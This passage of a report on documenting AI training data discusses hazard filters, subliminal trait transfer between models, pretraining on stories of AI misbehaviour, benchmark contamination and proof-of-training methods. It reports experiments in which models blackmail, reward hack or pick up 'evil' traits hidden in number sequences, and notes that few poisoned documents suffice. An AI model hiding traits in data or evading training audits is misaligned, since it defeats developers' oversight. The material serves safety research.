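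Licences are also easier to check in bulk than hazardous content, because one notice can cover a whole website. The Common Pile could therefore check domains by hand. Hazardous passages are scattered among ordinary ones, so checking a domain by hand would reveal little about its individual pages.

An opt-in licence rule excludes documents without a label, while a hazard filter keeps every document that its classifier doesn't flag, so in this respect it is more like a web opt-out. A developer could reverse the hazard filter's default and admit only sources that a reviewer had approved, but this would probably shrink the corpus as much as an open-licence rule does.

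Mistakes in licence filtering and hazard filtering also have different consequences. If a licence filter wrongly admits 50 documents instead of 5,000, about a hundredth as many owners are wronged. Admitting a hundredth as much hazardous text doesn't reduce the danger in proportion, since a model may learn a fact from very few documents.

Even accurate labels would not make filtering durable, because anyone with the removed data could train the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues, whose team also included AISI researchers, trained models on protein sequences. Curated databases already record the organism each protein comes from, so they could remove viral proteins by label, without a text classifier. Performance fell on viral proteins and barely changed on others, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the removed families restored the lost performance, at a computing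 cost of about $80 even for the largest model.

### The capability cost of each filter

A hazard filter is meant to lower a model's scores on hazardous subjects, whereas any fall in scores from a licence filter is unwanted. A developer using a hazard filter therefore has to measure the intended fall separately from any loss of capability on general tests.

The intended effect of O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter was 9.8 points, and the capability loss was 0.5 points. The table lists that loss beside the losses from two data rules in earlier experiments. Each loss was measured on a different set of general tests.

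| Rule | What it removed | Model size (parameters) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard word list | 8.4% of documents | 6.9 billion | 0.5 |
| Web opt-outs, January 2025 | 8% of tokens | 1.5 billion | 0.3 (without Winogrande) |
| Open licences only (Comma against FineWeb-Edu) | All text without an open licence | 1.7 billion | 7 |

The losses in the top two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. Both filters removed about a twelfth of a large web corpus and left the mix of subjects mostly intact, whereas an open-licence rule excludes most of the web. The amount and variety of the remaining text seem to affect capability much more than the reason for removing the rest.

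General benchmarks can understate how much useful knowledge a hazard filter removes. The proxy questions cover legitimate science, so the 9.8-point drop on them would also affect a virology student. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, which the model would read as part of the prompt. The weakness they found in their filter would then be useful. This approach wouldn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't control what users supply.

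A developer who trains only on openly licensed text would probably still need a hazard filter. Scientific papers made up much of the Comma model's training data, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their proxy documents from the biomedical literature. Selecting text by licence may therefore increase the share of the corpus that a hazard filter has to examine.

### What developers disclose about their filters

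Large developers say they filter their training data for safety, but the 2026 public statements below give no figures for how much they removed.

Meta described data filtering as the first of several layers of protection for its Muse Spark model. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra lists keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers as methods it "may" use to remove illegal content. Removing even 1 per cent of that model's corpus would have discarded more than 100 billion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more open about the limits of its filtering, which removed explicit content and some personal data but left detection of individual harms for future work.

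The missing numbers matter because filters don't always work. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's researchers found the filtering ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why it failed when O'Brien and colleagues' filter succeeded, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to find it.

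Stella Biderman, who proposed the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep their pretraining methods secret partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risk. If she is right, secrecy about whose text a company used also hides its safety work.

O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution, which is reasonable for hazardous text. Statistics don't need the same precaution. A company could publish the share of documents its filter removed, the classifier's error rates and the resulting change in scores without naming any of its sources.

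## What a record of safety-relevant data would need to hold

A licence record covers who owns a text and on what terms others may use it. It doesn't cover which model wrote the text or how the text describes AI, though recent experiments suggest that both can affect the conduct of a model trained on it. It also doesn't cover whether the text contains safety test questions, which can make test scores misleading if a model trains on them. Hazard filters aren't designed to detect these properties either.

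### Text written by another model

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, telling it to love cats.
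2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes says cats.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tried this with malicious teachers. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 that carried the strongest signal by its own estimate. The table gives the percentage of each student's answers that they classed as misaligned, meaning at odds with what the student's developers want.

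| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

The Qwen teacher strongly affected a student built on the same base model and barely affected the others. Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee transfer, since the Llama student hardly changed even with a Llama teacher. But a developer can't judge the risk without knowing which model generated the data.

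The teacher's prompt is also worth recording. Liu and colleagues measure how strongly a text *r* carries a trait by comparing its probability under two kinds of prompt:

```
preference gap of r
  = log P(r | prompt with the trait)
  − average of log P(r | neutral prompts)
```

Text that a teacher writes under the trait prompt has a positive gap on average, even if it consists only of numbers. When the team sorted such text into six groups by gap, Qwen students trained on the top group picked up a preference for owls far more often than those trained on the bottom group. The pattern was much weaker with Llama. An auditor who knew the generating model and its prompt could calculate the same gap. Nobody knows how well this would work on a real corpus, where the auditor wouldn't know which trait to look for.

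The effect can also grow with the amount of data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with an "evil" system prompt, then asked the students 300 unrelated questions. Language-model judges rated 10.7 per cent of answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 23.0 per cent after 20,000 and 33.7 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for a control student. A developer who tested only a small pilot batch would have underestimated the problem.

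Dong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the cross-model table above, found transfer between model families too. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of that name from its output. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples of this output then ranked GPT as its most likely identity. They conclude that giving the student a different base model is not a reliable safeguard, and ask developers to track the source model and the conditions under which it generated the data.

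There are good reasons to doubt how far this applies to ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found the effect with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model, but not with full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's parameters and takes more compute. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when its system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent under full fine-tuning. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a stronger way of inducing hidden biases that works without LoRA.

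All this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and pretraining updates every parameter, so the risk there could be much smaller. Still, recording which model generated the data and what prompt it was given takes almost no effort at the time, and this information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Text about how AI behaves

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such text behaves the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web data, and another used the same data with about 9 per cent removed to filter out most discussion of AI. Two more used ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and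 well for the other.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The team based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate to check whether the effect would carry over to them.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for documents (%) | Misaligned choices, separate scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
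| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because the increase from 45 to 51 per cent did not appear in the separate scenarios. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model may have had only a weak preference.

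After the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Its average score on general tests was up to four points lower. The team trained each version once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

Anthropic has seen similar effects in its own models. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, measured how often models cheat on a task to earn a high score. In their largest model, documents describing Claude as a cheat raised the rate from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and documents describing it as honest lowered it to 3.5. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports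 that documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 per cent. Such training also improved behaviour in ways that lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Two other experiments found that the effects of such text can weaken or disappear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the Tice team's documents between pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining. The documents shifted the model's answers to the Tice team's own scenarios, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On tests of agents, models given good examples, bad examples or neither did about equally well on average. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect, so its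 model was not a finished product.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about an invented shipping business whose dispatchers assign crews by a fair-minded charter instead of by price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a developer who only questioned the model would have missed the change.

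Together, these results are moderate evidence that text about AI affects conduct and good evidence that later training can undo the effect. A useful record would therefore tag text about AI and give the stage at which the developer used it. It would also need enough detail to show a set as small as 164 examples, which a list of the main sources would miss. Deliberate tampering is another reason for detail. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small number of planted documents can alter a model even when its corpus is very large.

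### Test questions in the training data

If a corpus contains test questions, a model can score well by remembering the answers. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that fairly small amounts of leaked material can inflate scores, even when the questions are reworded. Easy questions leak more often than hard ones, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), because hard ones tend to come from specialists and circulate less widely.

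*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination inflates scores. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks. Training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2 per cent, so a few thousand leaked items produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

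Unlike in those tests of ability, the error in safety testing can go either way. A model trained on the questions from a test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous than it is, and one trained on a test of good conduct will look safer than it is.

Kutasov and colleagues give the clearest example of the second error. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas that closely resembled their tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Misaligned choices on the tests fell from 22 to 15 per cent. Better-reasoned training answers brought the figure to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1 per cent. But this kind of training did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misaligned choices on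 the tests just as far and gave better results on the audit.

This training on near-copies was deliberate, but an accidental leak could mislead a developer in the same way. Searching for shared runs of words would not have caught the near-copies, because the dilemmas were new. A record of test overlap should therefore also mention data that somebody wrote with a particular test in mind.

### What existing formats cover

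Dataset makers can already choose from several standard forms. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are questionnaires that people answer in prose. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for listing the components of software, has a profile for datasets. The Data Provenance Standards come from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary websites use to describe their content to search engines. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that search engines can find datasets described in Croissant and that common machine-learning software can load them directly. An extension to Croissant adds fields for responsible AI.

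| Information | Datasheets | Croissant | SPDX dataset profile | Data Provenance Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Questions about collection | Creators, file locations | Supplier, collection process | Issuer, original source |
| Date | Question about the collection period | Publication date | Build and release dates | Issue date, generation period |
| Transformations | Questions about cleaning and labelling | Free text, in the extension | Preprocessing steps | Privacy tools only |
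| Parent datasets | Question about outside resources | Optional link | Typed link | Source's own metadata |
| Generating model | Free text | Free text | Optional link to a model's record | Method of generation |
| Hazard label, removal log, test overlap | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

All four also cover the licence, so source, date, transformations and parent datasets carry over with little change, although a developer would have to fill in fields that are currently optional.

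A developer might learn from a "method of generation" field that a machine wrote the text, but the subliminal-learning experiments suggest they also need to know the exact model, its base model and its prompt. A datasheet could hold all of this in prose, but software couldn't reliably search thousands of datasheets for one model.

Alongside each yes-or-no hazard label, the record has to name the classifier, its version and the threshold. A score of 0.6 may mean something quite different on the classifier's next version, and a developer who removes everything scoring above 0.5 keeps documents that a developer with a lower threshold would remove.

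Croissant already describes the split between training and test data within a dataset, but a developer can't use that to find out whether the training data overlaps with someone else's test data.

These formats mostly describe a dataset as a whole, while the risk may lie in a few items. Croissant also describes the columns inside a dataset, and *Croissant Baker* (2026) lists field names and data types among the format's main components. A dataset maker could therefore add columns for each item's generating model and hazard score and describe them in Croissant, without waiting for a new standard. The paper's tool, also called Croissant Baker, writes much of the description automatically, including for biomedical data that its owners are not allowed to upload. It includes responsible-AI information only when the user supplies it, since the files may not show where the text came from.

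### A record for one invented dataset

Suppose a developer wants 200,000 school chemistry questions with answers. They have a model write 240,000 from an openly licensed textbook collection, then remove 40,000. The last column of the record below gives the closest practice in the projects covered earlier.

| Field | Entry | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and source | CC BY; a model wrote the questions from textbook passages | Common Pile's licence records |
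| Parent dataset | Open Chemistry Textbooks 2.1, with a fingerprint of the files | LG AI Research's tracing agent |
| Dates | Textbooks collected June 2025; questions generated 3–9 March 2026 | Crawl dates in the EU form |
| Generating model | Exact version, base model and any later fine-tuning | The EU form asks which models wrote synthetic data |
| Generation settings | Full system prompt and sampling settings | None |
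| Text about AI | None found; keyword list version 4 | None |
| Transformations | Removed 14,000 badly formatted items and 23,790 duplicates | Filtering steps published for The Stack |
| Hazard label | Classifier version 3.2, threshold 0.5; removed 1,900 items | Research filters such as *Deep Ignorance* |
| Test overlap | Removed 310 items sharing 13-word runs with 40 named tests; no check for rewording | MixtureVitae's search |
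| Removal log | Fingerprint, date and reason for each of the 40,000 items | BigCode's list of opted-out repositories |

The hazard entry becomes more useful if the developer adds the classifier's error rates. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of hazardous items, and a manual check finds that 30 per cent of what it removed was truly hazardous. The number still in the dataset is then roughly:

```
hazardous items left
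  = removed × share truly hazardous × (share missed / share caught)
  = 1,900 × 0.30 × (0.05 / 0.95)
  = 30
```

Thirty items among 200,000 school questions may be acceptable, but a buyer can't judge that from the label "filtered for safety" alone.

The record would also allow something like a product recall. If researchers found a hidden bias in the generating model, every developer could search their records for datasets it had written. Without a field naming the model, they would have to use the style of the text to guess which datasets it wrote.

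Collecting this information is easy when a developer makes the dataset and much harder for a web crawl. Nobody can record which model generated a blog post if its author used a chatbot and didn't mention it. The form needs an "unknown" entry, which would be the most common one for many web corpora. Developers who buy or license data could do better by asking the sellers, as Adobe could have done with its stock contributors.

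Most of the fields have some precedent, as the last column shows. No project described here has kept all of them together, so the complete record is an untested proposal. It is unknown whether the record would prevent any harm or whether developers would fill it in accurately.

### Who should see the record

Public licence records let owners find their work and object, as programmers did with The Stack. A detailed public log of removed data could help owners too. A virology journal might find that a filter had discarded its whole archive, and researchers could see how much ordinary biology was removed with it. If only the company can see such errors, they may never reach anyone with a reason to fix them.

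But a list of the documents a classifier rated most hazardous would also be a reading list for somebody trying to build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* argues that collecting suitable text is the main obstacle to reversing a filter. If so, a public list with addresses would remove much of that obstacle.

Publishing only fingerprints would help, since nobody can read a document from its fingerprint. But an attacker with a million candidate papers could still compute their fingerprints and see which match. A lookup service has the same weakness, but its operator could restrict it to verified owners asking about their own pages, much as BigCode accepts removal requests only from the owner's account.

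Keeping the filter log secret also achieves little if the developer releases both the unfiltered corpus and the classifier, because anyone can run the classifier over the corpus and recover the list of flagged documents. To keep the log secret, the developer has to withhold one of the two, which makes the filter harder to check.

A reasonable compromise is to publish totals, error rates and broad subjects, and to show individual entries only to auditors. SPDX has a confidentiality rating with four levels, so a record could mark the log as restricted. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a similar arrangement for a public trust that would supply training data, with outside verifiers legally bound to keep what they see secret. Those verifiers would check which data a developer had used, not review hazardous documents.

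Restricted access to hazard logs is another untested proposal. Somebody would have to decide who qualifies as an auditor, pay the auditors and store the log securely. The public would also have to trust the auditors' conclusions, which is a weaker form of accountability than letting anyone search the Common Pile. That is probably worth accepting for text that could help someone make a weapon. There is no similar reason to restrict records of ordinary data's licence, any model that generated it or its overlap with test sets.

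Some test makers keep their questions private to prevent leaks, so a dataset maker can't check whether the data contains them. The test makers would have to search the dataset themselves or publish fingerprints of short passages from the questions.

### Proving what went into a model

Even a complete record doesn't prove that the developer trained on the listed data and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for a method that could establish this by letting a developer convince a checker that particular data produced a particular set of model parameters.

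The main approach is to repeat part of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a checker could do this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and logs the data used between one save and the next.
2. The checker picks some of these segments.
3. For each, the checker starts from the saved parameters and trains on the logged data.
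4. If the result differs too much from the next saved version, the log is false.

The chance of catching a developer who used unlisted data depends on how many segments it affected. If the checker reruns a random share *r* of the segments and the developer falsified *s* of them:

```
chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^s
```

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the checker repeats 3 per cent of them. If the developer used secret data in 100 segments, the checker would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 26 per cent for ten segments and 3 per cent for one. The low chance of catching a single segment is a problem for safety, because a few hundred examples or planted documents can matter and would easily fit into one. Checkers could rerun the last stages every time, since Baines and colleagues found that a little data had a large effect there.

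The method has other gaps. The developer might start from a model already trained on secret data, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* warns the checker to rule out. Repeating the training only nearly reproduces the original model, so the checker has to allow small differences, which a developer might use to hide cheating. Saved copies of the model also take a lot of storage. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take 1.4 million gigabytes.

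Choi and colleagues add two checks that need less computation. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, so that they can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The second relies on a model temporarily predicting text unusually well just after training on it. If a copy of the model saved during training shows no such improvement on the data listed for that point, the log is suspect. In their experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. Like other tests of a disclosure, the second check is weaker at finding data missing from the list.

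Cryptography could allow checks without showing the data to anyone. In a zero-knowledge proof, a developer convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of model parameters and proves that training on the dataset produced the parameters. Auditors can then ask questions about the committed data and receive answers with proofs. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents match a confidential list of fingerprints of hazardous material.

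These proofs are far from practical for large language models. According to the survey, proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a given answer, because training takes longer and needs far more computation. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that some of the cryptographic methods work only for tiny models. It proposes a faster method, based on fingerprints of the model's state at each training step, that aims to prove a developer did not use particular data. Most earlier statistical methods could not do this. Such a proof would be especially useful for safety, because a developer could show that a model had never trained on a given test or a withheld set of hazardous papers.

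These methods can confirm only that the model trained on the files the developer listed. Even a flawless proof would not reveal that the record wrongly describes a chatbot's output as human writing, because the model did train on the listed file. Someone would still have to check the entries against their sources.
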